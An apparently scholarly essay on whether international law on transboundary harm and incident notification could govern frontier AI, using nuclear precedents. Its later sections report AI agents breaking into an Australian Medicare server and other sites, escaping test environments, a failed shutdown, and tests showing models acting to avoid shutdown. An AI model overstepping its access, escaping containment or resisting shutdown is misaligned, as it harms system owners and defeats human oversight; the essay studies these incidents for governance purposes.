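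| Step in the 2001 articles | Has the Court confirmed it as general law? |
|---|---|
| Permit from the state of origin | Not as a separate duty, though Pemmaraju counts it as custom |
| Assessment of harm abroad | Yes, for industrial projects in 2010 and for all activities in 2015 |
| Notice and consultation | Yes, if the assessment confirms a risk |
| Wait of up to six months | No |
| Temporary suspension on request | No |
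| Compulsory fact-finding | No |

A state exposed to the risk could thus cite the Court's rulings to claim a right to an assessment and to talks. It could support a demand for a pause only with the Commission's articles, which are not binding by themselves.

### A model in training abroad

Suppose a private company is training an unreleased frontier model. A foreign government, with no such company of its own, learns from a former employee that early versions did well in tests of hacking and biology. It writes to the company's home government to ask for an assessment, notice and a pause.

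The home government would have a weak defence if it said that it does not run the company, because the articles make a state responsible for regulating activities in its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction, whoever runs them. It must set up a suitable system of rules and apply it. It could have a better defence if the company has its headquarters in one country and its data centres in another. Under the commentary, territory prevails when two states' claims to jurisdiction compete, but when several states have authority over an activity at once, each must comply with the articles, acting jointly where appropriate. The country with the data centres would be responsible for what happens inside them, and the country with the headquarters could hardly disclaim responsibility for a company whose managers and engineers work there.

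This could be unfair to a country that hosts foreign computers without understanding what runs on them. Pemmaraju recounts that developing countries raised the same problem after the gas disaster at an American-controlled chemical plant in Bhopal, India. The rapporteur Julio Barbosa proposed a presumption that a state knew the risks of activities in its territory unless the evidence showed otherwise, but this did not satisfy the developing countries. A court would probably expect less of such a host than of a rich state with its own AI experts, but it would still expect the host to ask what the data centre was for.

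The threshold of significant harm is easier to meet. The commentary places it above "detectable" but below "serious", and the harm can be to people, property or the environment. A long blackout or an epidemic would far exceed it. But the exposed state should be careful when citing the Court, which has described the customary duty as one to prevent damage to another state's environment. A state could, with some strain, argue that an epidemic is environmental harm, but it could hardly argue that a blackout is. The Trail Smelter award, on which much of this law rests, was about damage to farms and timber, so custom arguably protects property as well. The Court has not yet had to decide how far that protection extends when no pollution is involved.

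### The limit to physical consequences

The Commission limited the articles to physical consequences to exclude harm from monetary, social and similar policies. A state that raises interest rates therefore doesn't have to notify its neighbours under these articles, even if this impoverishes them. According to the June 2001 draft of the commentary, the harm must arise from the nature of the activity "in response to a natural law", and "not from an intervening policy decision". The Commission gave the example of a weapons depot. The articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion there, but not the risk of war, because storing weapons does not mean that anyone will use them in one.

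Limiting the rules to physical harm does not exclude AI altogether, because software can cause physical damage. The difficulty is in linking that damage to the AI's training, and how hard this is depends on the kind of accident or misuse.

| Scenario | Harm abroad | Human decision in between | Fit with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use the model to shut down a power grid | Blackouts, damaged equipment | The attackers' | Weak |
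| Someone follows the model's advice to make and release a pathogen | Disease | Several | Weak for the model, strong for a laboratory leak |
| The model escapes its developer's control and disrupts foreign systems | Physical damage, or only lost data and money | None to cause the harm | Best of the three, if the damage is physical |

An attack on a power grid resembles the use of the stored weapons, because somebody has to choose the target. The exposed state could reply that governments make "policy decisions", and that a criminal's choice is one of the dangers a careful government should expect. There is some sense in this, since a country that left plutonium unguarded could not easily deny responsibility for what thieves did with it. Ireland made a similar claim about terrorism at Sellafield, although no tribunal ruled on it. But by the same reasoning, a state might have to notify its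 neighbours before it let companies sell ordinary hacking tools or publish chemistry textbooks. A tribunal would need some way to distinguish a model that gives dangerous help that is unavailable elsewhere from everything else that criminals find useful.

A pathogen made with a model's instructions involves more steps. A released virus spreads across borders by natural processes, and a laboratory that let one escape would clearly fall within the articles. The state of origin would then be the state where the laboratory is located. The model's developer had no virus on its premises, and the model supplied instructions, perhaps to a user in a third country.

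Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developer can no longer direct or stop. If such a system copied itself to foreign computers and disabled a hospital's equipment, no person would have decided on the harm, so this case is the closest match to the exploding depot. The state of origin could still object that software has no explosive properties and that its effects depend on how other people have built and secured their machines. The exposed state could answer that every computation is a physical process, but that argument would also bring a misleading email within the articles and leave the limit with no purpose. A better argument is that the developer's machines sent out signals that physically damaged equipment abroad, without anyone choosing that result. Even this argument would probably fail if the system only deleted bank records.

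The customary duty may not have the same limit. Article 18 leaves other rules of international law unaffected, and the Court has not repeated the phrase "physical consequences" as a condition in its rulings on prevention. The Court also sometimes goes further than the Commission's drafters expected. In 2023 Pemmaraju thought climate change needed separate treatment because nobody could trace the harm to one source, but two years later the Court applied the duty of prevention to it in its climate opinion. However, greenhouse gases warm the planet by physical processes, so the opinion helps a state that cannot trace harm to one source much more than a state facing non-physical harm.

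Governments have sometimes made special treaties on other kinds of cross-border harm. The commentary mentions a 1927 convention against interference with other countries' radio communications and a 1936 convention that prohibits broadcasts inciting unrest in another state. Those treaties suggest that states can regulate this kind of harm when they want to, and that they did not think the general rule already covered it.

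### Foreseeability, causation and care

The state of origin is not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen. The test is what a properly informed observer knew or should have known, so a government is not excused because its officials underestimated the danger. The duty also changes as knowledge does. The commentary gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake, and new research that exposes a weakness in a structure can have the same effect. For AI, the developer's own documents may be the best evidence of what was foreseeable. A company that tests its models for dangerous biological knowledge, and promises to stop if it finds too much, can hardly claim that it never considered the risk. The tests and the promise show that this type of harm is foreseeable, but not whether a particular model could cause it.

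Before an accident, the exposed state need only prove risk, but afterwards it would have to show that the state of origin's lack of care caused its losses. In 2011 the seabed chamber of ITLOS gave an advisory opinion on states that sponsor private companies to mine the deep sea. According to Pemmaraju, it concluded that a court may not presume a causal link between the state's failure and the damage. A sponsoring state that had taken all necessary measures would owe nothing, even if its company could not pay. If the same rule applied to AI and the state had regulated the company properly, victims would bear any loss the company could not pay.

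The connection between a model and the harm would often be hard to prove. In 1986, Swedish scientists traced fallout to the western Soviet Union within hours, but it may be impossible to tell from the code used in an attack on a power grid which model helped to write it, and the attackers may have used several. The company's logs might contain the proof, but they would be in the state of origin. An exposed state could ask a court to let it rely on inferences as freely as Britain could in the Corfu Channel case.

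One of the earliest rulings on how much care a state must take concerned a private company. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy used to raid Union merchant ships. In the arbitration that followed, Britain argued that it owed only "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States argued for care in proportion to the danger. In 1872 the arbitrators preferred the American definition and criticised Britain's argument because it overlooked a government's duty to amend inadequate laws. A government today could not defend itself simply by saying that it has no law on training AI models.

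The *Alabama* award is a weaker precedent than it looks, because it rested on a treaty about neutral states in wartime and other countries never generally accepted its definition of due diligence. The Commission also cited a more recent example, the 1986 fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse in Switzerland that poisoned the Rhine. According to the commentary, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough. The standard in the articles is the care expected of "a good Government". To meet it for AI, a government would need to keep up with the technology, have officials who understand it, and be able to stop a company that broke its rules.

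The draft commentary of 2001 also put a greater burden of proof on the state of origin than on the complaining state, but in Pulp Mills the Court held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden. Our exposed state would therefore need some evidence, and the former employee's account might be just enough to support a documented request.

If the request succeeded, a six-month wait could matter more for AI than it does for a reactor. A reactor takes a decade to build, but a training run might take less than six months, and a company in close competition would regard the delay as a serious loss. The wait is therefore more valuable to an exposed state, and a government with a leading AI industry is much less likely to accept it.

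### The dispute over cyberspace

States have already argued about whether they must stop private people from harming other countries through computers. One side argues that the Corfu Channel rule against knowingly allowing harmful use of one's territory covers servers as well as shipping channels, and that no new treaty is necessary. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of cyber law by a group of experts, adopted this position. The scholar Akiko Takano, whom Pemmaraju quotes, compares cyberattacks with pollution and argues that environmental due diligence can adapt to the digital age.

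Kenny (2023) argues that there is no such general duty. In his view, due diligence is only a standard of care, and it binds a state only when attached to a specific rule. He reads Corfu Channel as a case about ships' right of passage, and Pulp Mills as one about a river treaty and environmental law. He also cites the 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, where the Court warned that a duty to prevent one kind of act does not establish a general duty to prevent others. His most direct evidence comes from the United Nations, where a group of government experts from 25 states agreed to describe due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary, non-binding norm.

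Kenny is right that due diligence depends on an underlying rule. He is less convincing on Corfu Channel, because the Court named freedom of maritime communication and the duty not to allow harmful use of territory as separate grounds. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have said that this duty applies to cyber operations, while Israel, New Zealand and Britain have doubted that state practice has yet produced a binding rule. The African Union and the European Union endorsed cyber due diligence in common positions in 2024, after Kenny's article appeared. Their endorsements weaken his claim that too few states believe they are bound, but several of the states with the most advanced cyber forces remain unconvinced.

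Even if the wider view prevailed, it might have little effect on AI. The cyber duty in its usual form begins when a state knows that someone is using its territory to harm another state. Most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual rejected a general duty to take preventive measures before that point. An exposed state could therefore use the rule to demand that a government stop an attack in progress, including one by a runaway AI system, but not to demand an assessment of a model still in training.

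### Extending the rules to AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden largely avoid the problem of physical consequences by basing their argument about AI on the right to life. A threat to everyone's life is plainly serious enough for human rights law. But a state owes human rights duties mainly to people under its own jurisdiction, so this argument more easily supports a claim by the developer's fellow citizens than one by a foreign government. It would also not cover a severe blackout that did not threaten humanity's survival.

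Tran sorts risks by how complex they are and how long the response takes. She classes nuclear accidents as relatively simple, with long-lasting effects. AI can cause every kind of harm in her classification, from a chatbot's libel of an Australian mayor to an escalating military crisis. She concludes that national liability laws are increasingly inadequate for harm that crosses borders, and considers strict liability and shared compensation funds as models. She does not claim that states already owe each other compensation, and she proposes no institution because rivalry between governments makes agreement unlikely.

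Pemmaraju thinks requirements for permits, assessments and cooperation could gradually extend beyond environmental hazards, possibly to cyberattacks, but he wants a different legal basis for risks that do not come from an activity's physical consequences. His view seems the soundest reading of current law. A state can invoke the existing rules over an AI accident that would harm people or damage equipment abroad, but its argument gets weaker with each human choice between the model and the damage. Governments would need a new agreement to cover deliberate misuse with any certainty.

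### Reactor accident rates and AI forecasts

The other difference between AI and nuclear power is the evidence of how likely an accident is. Engineers have published accident rates for reactors since the 1970s. In 1975 a team led by Norman Rasmussen estimated for the American nuclear regulator that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The team listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and worked out how often the pumps, valves and operators that should contain it would also fail. A review three years later found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty.

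Experience suggests that the review was right. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five of them have had core melts, in three accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times Rasmussen's rate, though the reactors were of several designs. Two reactors running for 60 years, as at Temelín, would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of a core melt at Rasmussen's rate and about 3 per cent at the observed rate. Most such accidents would release far less radioactive material than Chernobyl did, because modern plants have a containment structure. Austria and the Czech Republic could at least argue about the same equipment and about numbers that an engineer could check.

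Forecasts of AI risk are opinions about a whole field. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median answer gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. When the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, the median rose to 10 per cent. The second scenario is part of the first and so cannot be more likely, which suggests that many of the answers were probably rough impressions. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median among forecasters with a strong record on other questions was 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion did not close the gap.

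Tran goes further and calls the probability and severity of AI risks indeterminate, in the sense of the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty, where the odds are unknown. This reasonably describes what an insurer could price, but it would be a poor reason to ignore the danger. The Commission's definition covers a low probability of disaster, and even the sceptical forecast of 0.38 per cent fits that description.

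Tests of particular models are more useful to an exposed state than surveys. They can show that a model helps a novice plan an attack, or that it acts to avoid being shut down in an artificial setting, but not how often people will attempt such attacks or how often safeguards will fail. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make dangerous weapons. That uncertainty was a reason for caution, but nobody could calculate an accident rate from it.

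A tribunal might dismiss the danger as too improbable, as the English Court of Appeal did over Hinkley Point, or require notice anyway, as the Espoo committee did. The committee's approach suits AI better because there is no accepted accident rate that would justify dismissing the risk. That approach would support a request for an assessment of the model in training, including the test results that only the company and perhaps its government have seen. A state seeking a permanent ban would need much stronger evidence, most of which it would have to get from the same company.

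## Warning other states about AI incidents, 2025–2026

In June 2026 an AI agent, a model that can browse websites and run code with little supervision, broke into the server behind a public website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent belonged to the American company OpenAI, and the Australian government learned of the break-in only when OpenAI told it in September.

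### The Medicare portal

*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spends per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The agent was an internal test model without the safeguards of the company's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), it found that the Medicare server would run commands sent through its public reporting page without an account or password. It read internal program files and settings,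 and wrote a small test file to the server.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach at the time. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI began searching the records of billions of earlier test and training runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September.

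The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and reported it to the national cyber security centre. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. The institute is a new body whose job includes monitoring and sharing information on AI harms, according to the government's *Keep Australians safe*.

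The Australian government counted 84 days between the breach and the email. OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done for up to 55 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew and did not tell Australia. Emailing as soon as it knew would have removed only the second part of the delay.

The email was also badly addressed. OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own model and should have telephoned somebody senior. Instead, it wrote about a "security vulnerability", as an outside researcher might after finding a weak spot in someone's website. Its first account may also have been incomplete. In the email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of the month Stanciuc was reporting that the model had taken login details along with internal files.

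### What Australia and OpenAI did next

Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, made the breach public on 24 September in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly. He had just spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He complained that "it took the company way too long to inform the Government" and that the way it did so was also unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He said there was no evidence that the breach had affected any individual. He announced an urgent review, referred the matter to a parliamentary committee and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also described the breach to other governments in a speech at the UN.

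One journalist asked Albanese whether a foreign state was behind the intrusion. A government that finds an unexplained intruder in its health system may well suspect a hostile intelligence service, and an early message from the developer could prevent a diplomatic crisis. This benefit of prompt notice has no close parallel in nuclear accidents.

By then OpenAI had written separately to four Australian bodies: Services Australia and Victoria's health department on 10 September, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September, and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. Two of these belong to state governments, so no single office in Canberra would have received all four notices. The company apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It promised a taskforce of outside experts to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year,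 and credits from its cyber defence fund for Australian governments and businesses.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again before the parliamentary committee on 6 October. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account of the hearing, reports that the company had meanwhile given notice about a sixth government site.

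On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review without publishing the findings behind them. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date, but Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented compulsory reporting as settled. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

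### Whether anyone had to warn Australia sooner

Probably no state had a legal duty to warn others about the incident. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers only radiation. Article 17 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm is broader, requiring the state where an emergency originates to notify other states "without delay". But the articles are not binding by themselves, and they apply only to physical consequences, whereas the AI agent involved read and wrote files.

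Both texts also bind governments, so the duty here would have fallen on the United States, not OpenAI. In the Corfu Channel case, the duty to warn likewise depended on what Albania knew. In Albanese's chronology, the first notice came from the company. If American officials had not heard of the breach before then, they had nothing to pass on, and the only possible complaint against the United States would be that it had not made its companies report such incidents.

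Australia's existing reporting duties mostly fall on the victim of an intrusion. An organisation that loses personal data must tell the people affected, and the operator of critical infrastructure must report attacks on it, but neither rule requires the intruder to report the intrusion. The main computer offences require that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, which is hard to prove when an AI model chose the method during a harmless-sounding task. The review's recommendations include options for a new offence of failing to prevent such an incident.

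### The reporting rules in Europe and America

Governments elsewhere have begun to require reports on AI incidents, though mainly for their own use.

| Rules | Who reports | To whom | How fast | Must anyone tell an affected foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | First report in 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No, if it is outside the EU |
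| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | Frontier developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| US federal law on cyber incidents (2022) | Operators of critical infrastructure that suffer an attack | The federal cyber security agency | 72 hours | No |
| OECD reporting framework | Anyone, voluntarily | Whoever adopts the format | No deadline | No |

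The EU's rules come closest to what Australia wanted. The AI Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law. The code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show they comply, gives them five days to make a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. OpenAI has signed it. If the portal had been European and the breach serious enough, a report would have been due by about 17 August. The company could have objected that the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and this was an internal research model.

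The Act lets European authorities share confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to protect it, but does not oblige them to. Australia could therefore have received a warning under the EU's rules, but would have had no right to one.

California's law, in force since January 2026, has a higher threshold. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is also reportable if this happens outside a test and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach fits neither description. The state's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, which has no duty to send them abroad. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline but also serves a domestic purpose.

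As of June 2026, no federal statute required American developers to report AI incidents as such. The 2022 law on cyber incidents, like the Australian rules, requires the victim to report. This works for crimes such as burglary, because the offender is not going to report the crime, but it makes less sense when the intruder is a developer's own software and the developer has the best record of what the software did.

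The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, has worked on a common vocabulary that distinguishes an AI incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly do so. In 2025 it published a common format for reports, which could save time if governments ever agree to exchange them. It also runs a public monitor that gathers incidents from the news. The monitor would not have helped Australia, because it contains only what somebody has already disclosed.

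### Why a neighbour cannot measure an AI incident

In 1986 Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout with its own instruments and narrowed the source to five sites within hours. Australia had evidence of the Medicare breach on its own server, including a file the agent had left there, but apparently did not recognise it for almost three months.

Fallout carries physical evidence of where it came from, but an AI agent's visit to a website looks much like visits from other automated programs. The traffic can pass through rented servers in a third country, and ordinary server logs don't identify the model behind it. A state can improve its defences and keep better logs, but it has no cheap method of tracing an agent's origin comparable to air sampling for fallout.

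Outsiders can sometimes find traces of an AI incident. Transluce, an American research lab, came across data on the open web about what OpenAI's agents had done on US government sites. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the lab also found a failed attempt to hack a website of the Department of Education's civil rights office. The department had no evidence of any effect on its systems, so it might never have known about the attempt without Transluce. The lab found activity on other federal and state sites too, some of it "not clearly attributable to OpenAI". Even investigators who specialise in AI could not say whose agents were behind that activity, although it took place on the United States' own government websites.

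*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. A foreign government cannot see such near misses from outside, and it must also take a company's reassurances on trust. At the October hearing, Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, said that a review of its own records had found no unauthorised contact with Australian government systems, but Australia had no way to check the transcripts itself.

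Another difficulty is that the developer may not know an incident has happened. A reactor's operators usually know within minutes that something has gone wrong, although the leak at Sellafield's THORP plant in 2005 went unnoticed for months. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, has said that the company now monitors all training runs, not only released models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of his interview with MIT Technology Review. In June it evidently did not monitor them well enough. A notification deadline that runs from discovery would therefore give companies an incentive not to look for incidents.

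### Proposals for an agreement

Most proposals to model AI governance on nuclear governance have focused on inspections. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for the most advanced AI, with power to inspect systems and require audits. An agreement to notify other states of incidents would require much less. In September 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Venice and called for emergency preparedness agreements under which national AI safety authorities would commit to incident reporting, among other things. They did not say what would trigger a report or how soon it would be due.

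The Early Notification Convention is one model for such details. An older model is the 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. A similar agreement on AI incidents would suit two rivals who fear misreading each other, but it would leave out countries like Australia.

A treaty for AI would need at least five parts, which might run as follows:

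1. A government gives notice when an AI system from its territory has entered a computer system in another state without authorisation, has caused death, injury or the loss of an essential service there, or has escaped its developer's control and may do any of these things.
2. The duty covers all models of any developer that has trained at least one model above an agreed amount of computing power, including models that only its own staff use.
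3. The developer tells its government within 24 hours of having good reason to suspect such an incident, and the government tells the affected state within another 48. Developers keep records of what their agents do online and check them at least every two weeks.
4. Notice goes to a contact point that each government staffs day and night, and to a central office that forwards it to any other state at risk.
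5. The notice contains whatever the affected state needs to find the intrusion and repair the damage. The sender may leave out how the model works. The recipient keeps the details confidential until it has fixed the weakness.

The first trigger depends on access instead of harm, because establishing the harm from a break-in may take months. OpenAI's practice suggests that companies could apply such a threshold. When it began notifying dozens of outside organisations, it started with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise damaged a site, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026).

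Deciding which AI systems the duty should cover is harder. The EU uses a threshold of 10^25 computing operations in training and California uses 10^26, but developers keep building more capable models with the same amount of computation, so any fixed threshold will become outdated. Placing the duty on the developer avoids arguments about whether each experimental model is large enough. Governments would almost certainly exclude their own military and intelligence systems, as the nuclear powers excluded weapons in 1986. The exclusion would be more harmful for AI, because intelligence services deliberately break into foreign computers, and a state could pass off such an operation as a company's accident.

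The 1986 notification convention could also rely on the IAEA, which had existed for 29 years, to forward notices. AI has no equivalent body. The OECD has done the groundwork for reporting AI incidents, but China is not a member. In 2024 the United Nations opened a directory of national contact points for cyber incidents, which governments could use to send the first notices while they debate a permanent office.

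Notifying a state of a break-in raises a confidentiality problem, because the notice describes a vulnerability that others can exploit until somebody fixes it. The nuclear treaty hardly had this problem, since a notice about fallout is useful to everyone. OpenAI's email of 10 September outlined how to run commands on a government server, and nobody read it for a day and a half. The affected state needs the times, addresses and file names at once, but the public and other governments can wait for a summary.

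### Two tests of the draft

These terms would have required notice of the Medicare breach whether or not it did any harm. A trigger copied from the nuclear convention, which requires possible "safety significance" for another state, might have let OpenAI say nothing, since the agent apparently took no personal data. With a 72-hour limit from 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. If a fortnightly check had caught the breach, Australia would have heard by 5 July. That second date is optimistic, because OpenAI found the break-in only after the Hugging Face affair had prompted it to search, and a hurried check of an enormous number of runs could easily have missed it.

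The draft would have fit the other Australian cases less well. In New South Wales a model used login details embedded in a public crime map, and in Victoria agents used a key that had been left exposed. Both would count as unauthorised access, though a company's lawyers might dispute whether using a publicly visible key qualifies. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past the access controls but seem to have downloaded only public material. The draft would not require notice of a failed attempt. It probably should, because the target needs to know that someone is trying to get past its controls.

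In late September, OpenAI disclosed that agents had again reached the public internet when they were not meant to, the first such case since it had introduced new precautions. If an agent like these read a few public web pages before the company shut it down, no foreign system would be harmed and no particular state would be at risk, so nobody would be entitled to a notice. The nuclear convention likewise requires no notice of a reactor fault without a release.

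Requiring an urgent notice to every government would be a mistake. OpenAI has already told American agencies about models that only read public data on the agencies' websites, and officials who receive hundreds of such notices will stop opening them. Companies might also record fewer doubtful cases if each one set off an international alert. But escapes of this kind preceded the Hugging Face break-in, and governments that knew about them could have pressed OpenAI to improve containment before the break-in.

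Nuclear regulators solved a similar problem by sharing lessons from incidents separately from emergency warnings. Since the early 1980s they have exchanged confidential reports on faults and near misses through a system run by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. An AI treaty could likewise require each government to send the central office a summary every three months, giving the type of each failure and how it was repaired but no company names. The summaries would be only as complete as what developers told their own governments, so those governments would need the power to inspect developers' logs.

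## Courts, safety standards and bargaining power in AI disputes

Australia responded to the Medicare breach with a press conference, a parliamentary hearing and a review of its own rules. It did not sue the United States, and there was no obvious court where it could have. A state that fears an American or Chinese AI model lacks the options that Ireland and Austria had against foreign nuclear plants. Ireland had a treaty that let it take Britain to a tribunal, and Austria had a vote on the Czech Republic's entry into the EU.

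### International courts

| Route | United States | China | Use in a dispute about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLOS | Not a party | Party since 1996, but excludes some disputes, including those on military activities | Only for harm connected with the sea |
| General jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice | Ended its acceptance in 1986 | Does not accept it | None |
| Espoo Convention | Signed in 1991, never ratified | Not a party | Its list of projects does not include AI |
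| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Signed in 2024 | Has not signed | Negotiation, or another method both sides choose |

China joined UNCLOS but refused to take part when the Philippines sued it over the South China Sea in 2013, and rejected the award three years later. A claimant would also have to connect an AI accident with the sea. Ireland could do this easily because Sellafield discharged waste into the sea. An AI claimant might meet this requirement if a model sent ships off course, but not if it disabled a hospital.

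The United States withdrew from the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction after the Court agreed to hear Nicaragua's complaint about American support for rebels there. The Court ruled for Nicaragua anyway in 1986, and the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. China has a veto too, so a state that won a case against either country would depend on that country's willingness to comply.

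Some American allies have another way to bring the United States before the International Court of Justice. Treaties of friendship and commerce with Japan, Germany and several other countries let either side take disputes about the treaty there, and Nicaragua relied partly on such a treaty in its case against the United States. But these treaties protect traders and investors, so they would suit a complaint that Washington had cut Japanese firms off from an AI model better than a complaint that the model endangered Japan. They also make exceptions for essential security interests.

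The Espoo Convention covers large power stations, including those that supply data centres, but an assessment of a gas plant would address the plant's emissions and not the AI model being trained with its power. Parties to the convention can agree to assess a project that is not on its list, but only if the state of origin consents. The Council of Europe's convention on AI mainly protects human rights and lets its parties exempt activities that concern national security.

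The General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without American or Chinese consent, as it did on climate change. An opinion on AI could settle whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm covers damage done through software. It would not be binding, and it would be slow. The Assembly requested the climate opinion in March 2023 and received it 28 months later. A leading AI company would replace its best model several times in that period.

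### Suing the developer

A suit against a company, such as Upper Austria's case against ČEZ, does not need a state's consent. A foreign government can bring one in the developer's own country. After the Bhopal disaster, India sued the American company Union Carbide in New York for its citizens' injuries. In 1986 the judge sent the case to India, mainly because the witnesses and evidence were there, and in 1989 India settled for $470 million after claiming more than $3 billion. A government suing an American developer over an AI accident would have a better argument than India did for keeping the case in an American court, because the developer would hold the training records and logs.

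Victims may also be able to sue in their own courts. In 2004 members of the Colville tribes in Washington state sued the Canadian owner of the Trail smelter in an American court over slag it had dumped into the Columbia River. The court applied American pollution law to the company and held it liable in 2012. For AI, Ireland is again well placed, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have subsidiaries in Dublin that an Irish court could have jurisdiction over.

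Lawsuits over AI in foreign courts work best for winning compensation after an accident. American courts often enforce foreign judgments for money, but they seldom enforce foreign orders to stop an activity. To win an order before any harm occurred, a claimant would have to show that a particular model was dangerous, and it probably would not have the evidence.

Governments are usually immune from lawsuits in another country's courts. When Missouri sued China over the covid pandemic, American judges dismissed the claims about the spread of the virus and allowed only a claim about the hoarding of masks to proceed. In 2025 Missouri won a default judgment of $24 billion, which China rejected.

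### Safety standards for AI in 2026

Austria had no court to turn to, but it could still make technical arguments. Its engineers could compare Temelín's steam pipes with those of western European reactors, and the Czechs could invite the IAEA to inspect the plant. The agency conducts safety missions only by invitation, unlike its inspections for diverted nuclear material, but it bases them on published standards that both governments recognised.

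The most detailed safety standards for AI are the developers' own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability and requires safeguards during development for models that reach the Critical level. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards. The company's leadership can reject these recommendations, with oversight from a board committee, whereas a nuclear operator cannot overrule its regulator.

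Nuclear operators must also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is acceptably safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, adopts this as an aspiration but acknowledges that it is hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. An exposed state that demanded a nuclear-grade safety case would therefore be asking for a document that no developer yet knows how to write. The state could reasonably reply that this is a reason to train more slowly.

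A foreign government can still measure a company against its own promises. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, said that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a monitoring alert of the most serious kind was false. On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI seems to have missed its own target by about two hours. This failure is as concrete as Austria's complaint about untested welds, but outsiders know of it only because OpenAI published a report.

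Government institutes provide more independent evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests of their hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It also helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 before the model's release. As an exposed state, Britain has better access than Austria had to some of Temelín's test data. But this access depends on the companies' goodwill and perhaps on Washington's. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the unpublished American rules for frontier models leave it unclear whether developers may share models with foreign governments. Germany is still setting up an institute, and LawAI, a legal research group, considers the institute's remit unsettled.

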